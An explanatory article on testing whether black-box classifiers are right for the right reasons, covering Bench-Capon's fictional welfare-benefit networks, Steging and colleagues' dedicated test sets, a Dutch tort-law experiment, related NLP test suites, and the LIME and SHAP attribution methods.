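# Checking and correcting a black-box classifier's reasons against domain knowledge

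## How can a classifier be right for the wrong reasons?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes. For example, it might label an email as spam or not spam, or a benefit claim as grant or refuse. Programmers rarely write a modern classifier's rules themselves. They give a learning algorithm past cases with the right answers, and the algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's answers match. The model is often a black box, meaning that its inner workings do not show people why it chose one class over another. Such a model can give correct answers for reasons that an expert in the field would reject.

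Checking a classifier's reasons requires something to compare them with. Domain knowledge is an explicit statement of how to decide cases in a field, such as the rules and exceptions of a statute or the facts that judges weigh in a certain kind of dispute. Researchers have used it both to discover which reasons a trained model relies on and to change those reasons. Some of the clearest work comes from AI and law, a field that builds computer models of legal reasoning, because the correct rules there sometimes exist in writing before anyone trains a model.

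Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, trained neural networks to decide claims for a welfare benefit he had made up. The networks decided about 99% of new claims correctly, even though two of the benefit's six conditions had almost no effect on their decisions.

### Open texture and the choice of a fictional benefit

Legal terms have open texture when nobody can settle all their applications in advance. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but its wording leaves open whether it covers roller skates or a toy car. It is hard to write a program that decides such cases because there is no complete list of conditions to put into it. By 1993 researchers had tried having the user answer the open question, encoding an expert's judgement, setting rival rules against each other and comparing new cases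 with old ones. In Bench-Capon's assessment, none of these approaches had fully worked, and all of them needed an expert to analyse the concept first, which took much skilled labour.

Neural networks seemed to make domain experts unnecessary, since in its purest form the method requires only a stock of decided cases. The standing objection was that a network gives an answer without an explanation. In speech or image recognition a correct answer is justification enough, but a legal decision needs reasons that others can inspect. Some researchers had replied that one could recover the rationale by examining the trained network. In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, a later replication of the experiment, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) define the rationale as the knowledge structure that can justify a decision, such as the rule applied.

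Bench-Capon wanted to know whether a network could learn to decide cases from past decisions alone, and whether its rationale would then be acceptable. He also tried to extract explicit rules from the network, with mixed results. To judge the rationale, he needed a concept whose correct conditions were known. Nobody can state those conditions for a real open-textured concept, so he invented a benefit, wrote its conditions himself, hid them from the network and generated the past decisions from them. This also let him produce as many cases as he liked, with whatever mixture of failed conditions he chose.

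He admitted that a benefit with six crisp conditions is not open-textured. It only looks that way to someone who does not know the conditions, and the network was not given them. He also ran versions with the sharp boundaries blurred and reported broadly identical results.

### The six conditions

The benefit goes to pensioners, to help with the cost of visiting a husband or wife in hospital. Steging, Renooij and colleagues, in *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*, give the rules in logical form and label them C1 to C6. A claim succeeds if, and only if, all six hold:

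Eligible ⇔ C1 ∧ C2 ∧ C3 ∧ C4 ∧ C5 ∧ C6

| Condition | Requirement | Kind of condition |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | The claimant is at least 60 (a woman) or at least 65 (a man) | A threshold that depends on another fact |
| C2 | The claimant paid contributions in at least four of the last five relevant years | A count, in any order |
| C3 | The claimant is the patient's spouse | A fact that must be true |
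| C4 | The claimant is not absent from the UK | A fact that must be false |
| C5 | The claimant has less than £3,000 in capital | A simple threshold |
| C6 | The hospital is less than 50 miles away for an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away for an out-patient | A threshold that reverses with another fact |

Bench-Capon chose the conditions to represent the types found in real benefit rules. Steging and colleagues rank them by how difficult they should be for a network, from easiest to hardest: spouse, absence, capital, contributions, age and distance. The distance condition is difficult because it depends on the combination of two facts: how far the claimant lives from the hospital, and whether they visit an in-patient or an out-patient. Successful claimants can live near or far and visit either type of patient, so neither fact is informative alone. The age condition has a milder form of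 this problem, because sex is relevant only for people between 60 and 65.

Each piece of information that a classifier receives about a case is a feature. Twelve features are enough to apply the six conditions: age, sex, the five contribution years, marriage to the patient, absence, capital, patient type and distance. Bench-Capon added 52 "noise" features that had no bearing on the outcome, bringing the total to 64. He reasoned that people who do not know which facts matter will feed in every fact they have, and he wanted to see whether the irrelevant ones did any harm. They had little effect on the results.

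### Two ways to make a refused claim

A LISP program generated the claims. For the valid half, it picked values at random within the limits that each condition allows. Almost everything that follows depends on how it generated the other half, the claims that fail the rules.

For each of the six conditions, the program made one sixth of the refused claims fail that condition. It filled in the remaining features at random across their full range, so a claim designed to fail the age condition might also come from someone who was not married to the patient, or who had £8,000 in the bank. Data in which a refused claim may fail several conditions are called type A. Steging and colleagues found that the average refused claim in type A data fails 4.1 of the six conditions.

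In type B data, a refused claim fails exactly one of the six conditions. Take two men of 34, one from each type of data, who both fail the age condition. The type A claimant paid two years of contributions, is not married to the patient and has £7,200 in capital. The type B claimant paid all five contributions, lives in the UK, has £1,100 in capital and wants to visit his wife, an in-patient twelve miles away. A classifier can correctly refuse the first man without using his age because he fails other conditions too, but it can refuse the second only if it has learned the age rule.

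Bench-Capon trained his first networks on 2,400 type A claims. This kind of neural network consists of layers of nodes. The input layer has one node for each of the 64 features. Weighted links carry the values forward through one or more hidden layers to an output node, where 1 means entitlement and 0 means none. During training, the software compares each output with the right answer and adjusts the weights when they differ. He built three networks: one with a single hidden layer of 12 nodes, one with hidden layers of 24 and 6, and one with hidden layers of 24, 10 and 3.

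The 2,400 claims were the training data. Researchers measure what a classifier has learned, rather than memorised, by running it on test data, which are cases it was not trained on. Bench-Capon's test data were 2,000 more claims from the same program, started from a different random number. Accuracy is the share of test cases the classifier gets right.

### What the networks had learned

The three networks scored much lower when Bench-Capon ran them on type B claims than they did on the type A test.

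| Network (trained on type A data) | Accuracy on type A test | Accuracy on type B test |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 99.25% | 72.25% |
| Two hidden layers | 98.90% | 76.67% |
| Three hidden layers | 98.75% | 74.33% |

The left-hand scores look excellent, and Bench-Capon thought they might be acceptable even in a legal application. The right-hand scores are poor. If half the claims in the type B test were valid, as they are in the later replication, a program that granted every claim would have scored 50%. On the same assumption, if the networks granted all the valid claims, they also granted about half of the invalid ones.

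He located the problem by testing one condition at a time. To test the age condition, he constructed claims that met the five other conditions and varied the age from 0 to 100 in steps of five, for men and for women. A network that had learned the rule would output 0 for women under 60 and men under 65, and 1 from those ages on. The networks with one and two hidden layers output values close to 1 at almost every age, including very low ones, regardless of sex. The network with three hidden layers did respond to age and sex, but it classified people as pensionable far too young, and its age thresholds for men and women were about fifteen years apart instead of five.

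He did the same for distance and patient type. All three networks produced a flat line close to 1, so they accepted any distance for any patient. Two of the six conditions in effect had no influence on the decision. A woman of 25 with an out-patient husband a mile from the hospital would have received the benefit if she met the other conditions.

A sound rationale is a learned way of deciding that agrees with the domain knowledge on every condition, not only on typical cases. None of these networks had one. Higher accuracy didn't indicate a sounder rationale either, since the only network that used age and sex at all scored lowest on the type A test. Bench-Capon concluded that performance "is no proof that the rationale is sound".

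### Why four conditions are almost enough

A network can ignore a third of the rules and still be right 99 times in 100. Bench-Capon explains this with arithmetic about the refused claims. A set of 2,400 claims contains 1,200 refused ones, with 200 designed to fail each condition. He supposes that any given condition fails about half the time when the program fills in the other features at random.

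A network that tests only the spouse condition and ignores the rest would correctly refuse the 200 claims designed to fail that condition. It would also refuse half of the other 1,000, because those claimants happen not to be married to the patient either. That makes 700 out of 1,200. A network that tests two conditions refuses the 400 claims aimed at those two, then half of the remaining 800, then half of the 400 still left, for a total of 1,000. With three conditions the total is 1,125. With four it is 800 + 200 + 100 + 50 + 25, or 1,175. That last network wrongly grants only 25 claims and correctly grants all 1,200 valid ones, so it gets 2,375 out of 2,400 right, which Bench-Capon gives as 98.95%. The scores he had measured were 98.75% to 99.25%.

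The match is striking, but the assumption of even odds is rough and understates the problem. Steging and colleagues later published a range for every feature, which makes it possible to calculate how often random values satisfy each condition. The calculation below appears in neither paper and assumes that the 1993 program drew its values from the same ranges.

Take a network that applies C2 to C5 perfectly and ignores C1 (age and sex) and C6 (distance and patient type). It can go wrong only on a claim that the program designed to fail C1 or C6, and even then only if C2, C3, C4 and C5 all hold by chance. The chances are these:

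- For C2, five yes-or-no contribution years can fall out in 32 equally likely ways. Six of those contain at least four paid years, so the chance is 6/32, or 0.1875.
- For C3 and C4 the chance is 0.5 each.
- For C5, capital runs from 0 to 10,000 and must be under 3,000, so the chance is 0.3.

0.1875 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.014

The network therefore wrongly grants about 1.4% of the 400 claims designed to fail C1 or C6. That is between five and six claims, whereas Bench-Capon estimated 25. The network's expected accuracy on type A data is about 99.8%. In type B data, these claims never fail another condition by chance, so the network wrongly grants all 400. They make up one sixth of the set, so its accuracy is 83.3%.

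The same method gives the expected score of even cruder rules:

| Conditions applied | Type A accuracy, even odds | Type A accuracy, published ranges | Type B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2 only | 79.2% | 92.2% | 58.3% |
| C2 and C5 | 91.7% | 98.1% | 66.7% |
| C2, C4 and C5 | 96.9% | 99.3% | 75.0% |
| C2, C3, C4 and C5 | 99.0% | 99.8% | 83.3% |
| All six | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A rule that used only contributions and capital would be right on 98% of type A claims. This is mostly because few random claimants have paid contributions in four years out of five, and few have little enough capital to qualify.

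The 1993 networks scored around 99% on one kind of data and 72% to 77% on the other, below the 99.8% and 83.3% in the four-condition row. So Bench-Capon's explanation cannot be quite complete. The networks neglected age and distance, but they must also have made mistakes about the other four conditions. Their scores are close to the three-condition row, but they did not necessarily use only those three conditions. Networks could give various conditions too little weight, without ignoring them, and still score about the same.

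Networks trained on more data get closer to the four-condition figures. When Steging and colleagues trained networks of the same three shapes on 50,000 type A claims, accuracy was 99.8% on type A tests and between 81% and 83.5% on type B tests.

The calculation also suggests why training does not close the gap. The algorithm changes the weights in response to errors. Once a network has mastered C2 to C5, it can get only five or six of the 2,400 training claims wrong by ignoring age and distance. Each of these claims has 64 features, 52 of which are noise. A type B training set of the same size would contain 400 claims that the network could get wrong this way.

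On a test of 2,000 type A claims, the four-condition rule makes about five more mistakes than the full rule. The real networks made between 15 and 25 mistakes on that test, possibly for several reasons, so a difference of five is too small to stand out. Accuracy on such data therefore cannot be used to distinguish the full rule from the partial one. A larger test drawn in the same way would measure accuracy more precisely but would not show which condition was missing.

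### Which kind of data does the world supply?

So it matters whether real case files look more like type A or type B data. Bench-Capon saw an argument for type B. People seldom apply for a benefit they have no hope of getting, so most real refusals should fail on only one or two conditions, and by a small margin. He did not think the argument was conclusive, because it assumes that claimants have some idea of the rules.

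If he was right about claimants and an agency still trained its network on data like type A, accuracy would fall from 99% to about 75% in use, and the errors would harm real people. But if the training and test records came from the same place, testing would not reveal the problem. Retraining on type B data brought two of the networks much closer to the true age and distance rules, yet hardly changed their accuracy on the type A test. Someone who did not know the conditions could not have told from that test which set of networks had the better reasons.

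An outsider would not have known where to look, either. Bench-Capon varied age separately for men and women because he already knew that sex changes the pension age. The raw weights did not show that sex mattered more than some of the noise features. An outsider who found four conditions at work in a network would also have no reason to suspect that there should be six. Two different rules can agree on nearly every case in the file. Bart Verheij, who later co-wrote the replication, made the general point in a commentary on the 1993 paper that the patterns in a set of decisions do not determine the rules that produced them.

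Verheij recounts a 1999 objection by the legal scholar Dan Hunter, who doubted that the experiment had much to do with law. Hunter praised the paper's method, but because both the training cases and the test cases came from rules, he held that the networks were only simulating a doctrine somebody had already written down. Verheij grants that the networks do not develop as circumstances change, cannot take in a landmark precedent, and have no place for the values that guide a judge. He also thinks Hunter missed the importance of the result about reasons, and he seems right. The fictional benefit is about as easy as a legal domain gets, because its conditions are sharp and its past decisions contain no errors. If a network can score 99% there and still miss two of the six conditions, a high score in a messier domain is weaker evidence of sound reasons.

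### What an explanation has to do

An official who used one of these networks would eventually have to explain a decision. Researchers judge such explanations by two qualities that are easy to confuse. Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with the reason a person would give, while faithfulness is how well it reflects what drove the model's output.

Suppose a woman of 70 meets all six conditions, and the network with one hidden layer grants her claim. A benefits officer would explain the decision by writing, "She is over 60, she is married to the patient, her contributions are in order." That explanation is plausible but unfaithful to the network, whose output would have been much the same had she been 20. "Her age played no part" is faithful on that point, but the officer would find it alarming. Soundness is a property of the model's way of deciding, not of the explanation. If the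 rationale is unsound, a faithful explanation lets the official see that something needs fixing, while a plausible one hides the fault.

European law gives some people a right to an explanation, and the wording of the leading judgment leans towards faithfulness. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Case C-203/22 concerned an Austrian mobile operator that refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), its press release on the judgment of 27 February 2025, the organisation responsible must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which personal data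 were used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is what Bench-Capon tested for age in his networks. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to an authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests. The EU's AI Act adds a right for decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in its Annex III, such as those that assess eligibility for public benefits. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the official online text, a person whom such a decision significantly and adversely affects can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already provides for this. As of December 2026 that right applies formally but has little or no practical force. Article 86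 took effect on the Act's general starting date, 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus* (2025), a presentation to member states about the draft of that regulation, explained that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so Article 86 does not yet bind anyone.

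## How can test cases show which rules a model has learned?

People can find out which rules a model applies without getting any explanation from it. Bench-Capon did so by testing one condition at a time, though his paper does not record how many test claims he used or exactly how he made them. Steging and colleagues turned the idea into a general method with three steps:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on an ordinary test, and continue only if it is high enough.
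2. Use expert knowledge to choose the conditions worth checking, and build a dedicated test set for each. In a dedicated test set every condition but one holds, so only a model that has learned the remaining condition scores well.
3. Score the model on each set, and compare its outputs with those of a perfect model.

There is little point in studying the reasons of a model that is too inaccurate to use. Steging and colleagues let the domain expert decide how much accuracy is enough. The second step also depends on the expert, who has to know the rule. The third step requires only the model's answers, so the method works for any classifier, however opaque.

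Steging and colleagues compare their test sets to unit tests in software. A payroll program might contain a function that works out overtime pay. A unit test gives that function 45 hours of work and checks that it returns the right sum. The rest of the program takes no part, so a wrong sum points to a fault in the function. Nobody can take the age rule out of a neural network and run it alone, but a careful choice of cases isolates it almost as well. If C2 to C6 all hold, the benefit rule shrinks to

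Eligible ⇔ C1

and the right answer depends only on the claimant's age and sex.

### Building a test for the age condition

The easiest way to make such cases is to start from a valid claim. Steging (2022), in *Responsible AI*, a set of lecture slides, gives one from a woman of 84. She has paid four of her five contributions, is married to the patient, is not absent from the UK and has £1,569 in capital. Her husband is an out-patient at a hospital 74 miles away. If the tester changes only her age and sex, five claims are enough for a rough check:

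| Claimant | Right answer | Likely fault if the model gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Woman of 30 | Refuse | It ignores age, or its threshold is far too low |
| Woman of 55 | Refuse | Its threshold for women is too low |
| Woman of 60 | Grant | Its threshold for women is too high |
| Man of 60 | Refuse | It applies the women's threshold to men |
| Man of 65 | Grant | Its threshold for men is too high |

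Given the published feature ranges, only one or two of the 2,400 claims in an ordinary type A test fail the age condition but meet all the others.

Steging and colleagues' dedicated set is a larger version of the table. It combines 20 ages, in steps of five years, with both sexes, and includes each of the 40 combinations 1,000 times. The other features vary at random within the limits that keep C2 to C6 true. The right answer is "grant" for 17 of the 40 combinations and "refuse" for the rest. A useless model that grants every claim therefore scores 42.5%, and one that refuses every claim scores 57.5%. The set for the distance condition has the same design, with 20 distances and two types of patient. Exactly half its claims are valid, so both models score 50%.

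A model can score highly on a dedicated test set without having learned the whole condition. With ages in steps of five, 60 is the only age at which men and women should get different answers. A model that ignored sex and granted every claim from the age of 60 would be wrong only about men of exactly 60. That is one of the 40 combinations of age and sex, so the model would still score 97.5%.

Comparing outputs in the third step guards against this. Steging and colleagues plot the network's output against age, with separate lines for men and women. For a perfect model, each line jumps from 0 to 1 at the pension age for that sex. A model that ignored sex would produce the same line for both, whatever its score. In the plot for distance, a perfect model's in-patient line drops from 1 to 0 at 50 miles, while its out-patient line rises from 0 to 1.

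### Fifty runs with modern networks

The 1993 paper leaves out settings such as the learning rate, so Steging and colleagues could not copy the original networks exactly. They kept the three shapes and built the networks with scikit-learn, a widely used software library. To make sure that no result depended on one lucky or unlucky network, they generated new data, trained and tested 50 times over. They also trained networks on 50,000 claims as well as the original 2,400, in case the 1993 networks had failed simply for lack of data. These are the average scores of the networks trained on type A data:

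| Training claims | Hidden layers | Type A test | Type B test | Age–sex set | Distance–patient set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 1 | 98.97% | 72.39% | 52.14% | 50.05% |
| 2,400 | 2 | 98.87% | 72.56% | 53.19% | 50.06% |
| 2,400 | 3 | 98.92% | 70.97% | 50.45% | 50.03% |
| 50,000 | 1 | 99.80% | 80.98% | 60.22% | 64.44% |
| 50,000 | 2 | 99.79% | 83.49% | 65.04% | 66.50% |
| 50,000 | 3 | 99.78% | 82.89% | 64.45% | 64.20% |

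The networks trained on 2,400 claims had learned nothing useful about distance. They scored 50%, the same as a model that grants every claim, and the score varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.09 percentage points for the one-layer networks. On the age–sex set, those networks did worse than a program that refuses everyone. If they granted all the valid claims, they refused only about one in six of the invalid ones.

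Under the same assumption, the one-layer networks trained on about twenty times as much data still rejected only about three in ten of the invalid claims in either set. So a shortage of data contributed to the problem in 1993 but wasn't the main cause.

To test whether the two conditions were too hard for networks of this size, Steging and colleagues simplified the benefit so that it depended only on the age and distance conditions. They removed the other four conditions and all 52 noise features, leaving only age, sex, patient type and distance. After training on 50,000 type A claims from this domain, networks with two hidden layers scored 99.88% on the age–sex set and 98.14% on the distance–patient set. Those with three hidden layers scored 99.70% and 98.06%. Their output plots came very close to the ideal ones, with the jumps in the right places.

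Steging and colleagues point out that a refused claim in the simplified domain can fail at most two conditions instead of six. The paper does not calculate how this changes the training data, but the published ranges imply that about 29 of 50,000 type A claims fail only the age condition in the full domain, compared with about 6,250 in the simplified domain. The same networks that almost ignored age in the full domain learned the rule nearly perfectly in the simplified one. The experiment changed everything at once, so it can't rule out that removing the noise features also helped, but Bench-Capon had found that the noise did little harm.

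### Exceptions in a real statute

The fictional benefit has no exceptions, and every condition has to hold separately. Real statutes are often less tidy. Steging and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on a part of Dutch tort law, which settles when a person must pay for damage they have done to someone else. Their rules come from Articles 6:162 and 6:163 of the Dutch civil code, in a logical form based on the work of Verheij (2017), in *Formalizing Arguments, Rules and Cases*. There is a duty to repair the damage if, and only if, five conditions hold:

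| Condition | When it holds |
|---|---|
| Damage | Someone suffered damage |
| Causation | The act caused the damage |
| Unlawfulness | The act broke an unwritten rule of proper social conduct, or it violated a right or a statutory duty without a ground of justification |
| Imputability | The person was at fault, or is answerable for the cause by law, or is answerable for it by common opinion |
| Purpose | The act did not violate a statutory duty that was meant to prevent a different kind of damage |

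A driver who carelessly dents a parked car has to pay. The dent is damage, the driver caused it, the act violated the owner's right without justification, and the driver was at fault. A ground of justification, such as an order from a police officer, can remove the duty to pay. Under the purpose condition, someone who violates a safety regulation also does not have to pay for a kind of damage that the regulation was not meant to prevent.

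Ten yes-or-no features describe a case: damage, causation, three kinds of violation, justification, three grounds of imputability, and whether the statutory duty protects against the damage in question. They allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different cases, and 112 of these lead to a duty. In their account of the formulas, Steging and colleagues swap the labels "unlawfulness" and "imputability." The wording of the statute and the sizes of the test sets show which label belongs to which formula, and the names here follow the statute.

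Networks trained on 5,000 cases learned the domain perfectly or almost perfectly. This proves little, because 5,000 cases can include nearly all of the 1,024 possible ones, and Steging and colleagues remark that a lookup table would then do just as well. They also trained networks on 500 cases, half of them with a duty and half without, which covered about 35% of the possible cases:

| Hidden layers | Ordinary test | All 1,024 cases | Unlawfulness set | Imputability set |
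|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.45% | 97.24% | 92.80% | 91.22% |
| 2 | 99.03% | 98.27% | 95.71% | 94.38% |
| 3 | 98.23% | 96.83% | 92.96% | 91.45% |

Scores of 91% to 94% on the imputability set are only 3.5 to 6.5 percentage points above the 87.5% that a model would score by always answering "yes". An act is imputable if any of the three grounds is present, so seven of the eight combinations of grounds lead to a duty. The correct answer is therefore "yes" in 112 of the 128 cases and "no" in 16. Only the 16 "no" cases, in which the person is not answerable on any ground, can distinguish a model that always answers "yes" from one that has learned the rule.

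According to Steging and colleagues, the networks with three hidden layers classified every "yes" case correctly, so all their errors fell on those 16. Their accuracy of 91.45% therefore means they wrongly predicted a duty in 68% of the non-imputable cases. If the other networks also got every "yes" case right, the figure is 70% for those with one layer and 45% for those with two. So two of the three types mostly failed to apply imputability where it made a difference, and the third applied it in just over half of those cases.

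The published output figures do not fit these accuracies, either in Steging and colleagues' paper at the 2021 International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law or in their longer workshop paper on the same experiment. In both, they give the three-layer networks' mean output on non-imputable cases as 0.875 and conclude that the networks got 87.5% of these cases wrong. That would be 14 errors out of 16 and an accuracy of 89.1%, not 91.45%. The mismatch is larger for unlawfulness, where a mean output of 0.018 on lawful acts implies an accuracy of about 99.4%, but the reported figure is 92.96%.

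Neither version explains the difference. The output figures may come from a single network instead of the average over 50 runs. 0.875 is exactly 14/16, and 0.018 is 1/56 rounded, which would be one error among the 56 lawful acts in the unlawfulness set. This is only a guess, but if it is right, the main finding would still hold, and 68% would be the better estimate of how often the three-layer networks went wrong.

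*Artificial Intelligence as Law* (Verheij, 2020) illustrates the danger of having mostly cases with the same answer, using an imaginary machine that predicts Dutch criminal verdicts. The machine has one button and always answers "guilty as charged". Based on national statistics, it would be right in 91 cases out of 100, yet it contains no information about how to decide whether anyone is guilty.

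The Matthews correlation coefficient is a better measure for such sets. It combines both kinds of right answer and both kinds of error into one number, which is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for a model that always gives the same answer. Steging reports 0.2582 for the imputability set, which shows the failure much more clearly than the accuracy of 91.45%. This coefficient is lower than expected, since a network with that accuracy and no wrong refusals would score about 0.53.

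The cause is similar to the one in the welfare domain. Of the 912 possible cases without a duty, 896 fail some condition other than imputability. The other 16 fail only the imputability condition, and about four of them would appear among the 250 "no" cases in a training set of 500. A network could misclassify those four and still classify more than 99% of its training data correctly.

### Similar tests for text models

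Language researchers had built tests of this kind shortly before. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. In 2019, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen suspected that models used a shortcut, answering "yes" if the second sentence reused the words of the first. Their test set, HANS, contains many pairs for which this shortcut gives the wrong answer. For example, "The judge was thanked by the clerk" does not imply "The judge thanked the clerk", although every word of the second occurs in the first. Models with high scores on ordinary tests got most of these pairs wrong.

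Two projects from 2020 made the approach more general. Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets, in which people who know a dataset well make small edits to its test items, usually to change the right answer. For example, changing "gripping" to "tedious" in a film review should turn a positive label into a negative one. CheckList, by Ribeiro, Wu, Guestrin and Singh, borrowed from software testing. The tester lists abilities a model should have, such as handling negation, and writes templates that produce many short cases for each. Some tests change a detail that shouldn't affect the answer, such as a person's name, and check that the answer stays the same. In the welfare domain, the equivalent would be to change one of the 52 noise features.

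These projects used pieces of knowledge that no competent reader would dispute, such as the difference between thanking someone and being thanked. None of them had a complete rule to start from, because nobody can write down the conditions under which one English sentence implies another.

*Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) reports the same kind of shortcut in two small language models, with about 600 million and one billion parameters. The paper tests how well they decide when to call a tool (an outside program such as a search engine). Both did worst on 72 items for which the right response was not to call one. Mentioning something that looked like a tool was nearly enough to trigger a call, whatever the rest of the sentence asked for.

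The make-up of a test set can produce a false finding. In *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open*, scores on English and Spanish items differed widely, but the two languages had different mixes of sentence templates, so the study does not attribute the gap to language. Steging and colleagues avoided this problem in the welfare domain by filling in the other features at random, so that claimants aged 30 and 70 differed, on average, only in age.

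### Where the method falls short

A dedicated test set shows only whether a model has learned the condition it targets. Steging and colleagues built such sets for only two of the six welfare conditions, age and distance, which Bench-Capon had already found missing. The type B scores suggest, as they did in 1993, that the other four needed checking too. The one-layer networks trained on 2,400 claims scored 72.39%, well below the 83.3% that a model would score if it missed only age and distance. Wrong refusals of valid claims explain at most about one percentage point of the difference, because the valid claims in both tests come from the same program and the networks made only 1.03% errors on the type A test. So the networks must have granted roughly 30% or more of the claims that failed only on contributions, marriage, absence or capital.

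More ordinary tests would not necessarily have helped. In *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction* (2026), an AI agent wrote regular expressions, patterns that define the strings of text a program should accept. The agent's solutions passed every hidden test, but further tests aimed at likely weak spots found errors in about a quarter of them. For example, some patterns accepted an empty string or a string with a missing ending.

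A more basic difficulty is that the method requires a known rule. In *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2023) acknowledge that when full domain knowledge is available, a model built directly from it would beat their networks on performance, soundness and explainability. The method therefore works best in the domains that least need a trained classifier. Steging's advice for fields without a known rule structure is to "test what you do know."

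This is good advice, but it is hard to follow using the method as described. To isolate the age condition, the tester has to make every other condition true, which requires knowing what the others are. Contrast sets suggest a way to avoid this. An official who knew only that claimants must be of pensionable age could take claims that the agency had rightly granted, change each claimant's age to 30 and see whether the model now refused them. The original claims must have met all the other conditions, whatever those are. This works for any condition that a valid claim must meet, provided that the edit does not make the claim fail another one.

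A known rule may also be only one interpretation of the law. The text of Article 6:162 makes a ground of justification an exception to all three kinds of unlawful act. The formula applies this exception only to violations of rights and statutory duties, which is how legal scholars often interpret the article. A network trained on judgments that followed the literal text could therefore fail the unlawfulness set even if it had correctly learned the rule those judgments applied.

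Dedicated sets also reveal little about combinations of conditions. If a network applied the distance rule correctly to women but not to men, its score on the distance–patient set would be mediocre, and the plot against distance would blend the two groups. A tester could split the results by sex, but would first have to suspect that sex affected them. Checking every possible case is feasible in the tort law domain, which has only 1,024, but the 12 relevant features of the welfare domain allow about 52 billion.

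Some conditions cannot vary separately. In the tort law formula, violating a statutory duty helps to make an act unlawful, but it can also cause the purpose condition to fail. Steging and colleagues therefore had to leave cases out of the unlawfulness set whenever the duty protected against some other kind of damage. They built no separate set for the purpose condition, so neither dedicated set tests it. They also acknowledge that the method does not yet specify how to construct the test sets, and suggest using information about the domain and the distribution of cases.

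The last difficulty is that test cases may be rare or absurd. Steging and colleagues concede that their generated data need not have a realistic distribution. Ages in the age–sex set run from 5 to 100, so about a quarter of the claims that a model should refuse come from married people aged 15 or younger with at least four years of contributions. Wrongly granting these claims would cost a real agency nothing, while wrongly granting those of 55-year-olds might cost it a great deal, but the score counts both errors equally. A low score on a dedicated set is therefore good evidence that the model has not learned the condition, but a poor estimate of how many mistakes it will make in use. To estimate that, the agency would have to weight each age by the number of applicants of that age.

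## Do feature-importance explanations reveal faulty reasons?

A dedicated test set can only check a condition that the tester already knows. Feature attribution seems to require less prior knowledge. It explains a decision by giving each input feature a number for its influence on the model's output, so an expert could read the list and notice that distance, for example, has little influence. LIME and SHAP, two of the most widely used attribution tools, work on any classifier because they need only its outputs for the cases they feed into it.

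### LIME: a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. A complicated model may have no simple description overall, but close to a single case a weighted sum of a few features often imitates it well. LIME looks for that sum in four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the case. For a text, the program deletes words at random. For an image, it greys out patches. For a row in a table, it adds random noise to the values.
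2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the outputs, using only a few features. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME picks the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the altered copies z. For each copy, f(z) is the black box's output, and g(z′) is the linear model's estimate of that output from z′, which records which parts of the original are still present. The weight π(z) equals exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Ω(g) penalizes complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite if g uses more than a set number of words.

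Feature-importance explanations have exposed faulty reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of the test posts correctly. LIME, a feature-importance method, showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training documents, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. A second classifier, trained with many such words removed, did worse on the original test (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). After comparing explanations side by side, people with no training in machine learning usually picked the second classifier as the better one, although the first had the higher test score.

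Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is strongly non-linear even near the case. The welfare benefit's distance condition is non-linear in this way. An example that is not in their paper starts with a valid claim for visits to an in-patient twelve miles away. Altered copies of the claim may change the patient type, move the hospital beyond 50 miles, do both or do neither. A perfect model refuses the copies with exactly one change and grants the rest. If all four kinds of copy count equally, the best linear fit gives patient type and distance a coefficient of zero. If the copies with both changes count for almost nothing, each coefficient is close to 1. So whether LIME reports these features as irrelevant or decisive can depend on σ, a setting of the tool.

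### SHAP: sharing out the output

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's earnings fairly among its members. SHAP treats the features as the team and divides among them the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output.

Start with the average output over all cases. Then fix the features, one at a time, to the values they have in the case at hand, and note how much the average moves at each step. The size of a feature's step can depend on which features came before it, so its Shapley value is its average step over all possible orders:

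φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

- φᵢ is the Shapley value of feature i.
- F is the set of all features, and |F| is how many there are.
- S is a set of features that does not contain i. The sum runs over every such set, including the empty one.
- v(S) is the model's average output over cases that share the case's values for the features in S.
- The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The exclamation mark stands for a factorial, so 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1.

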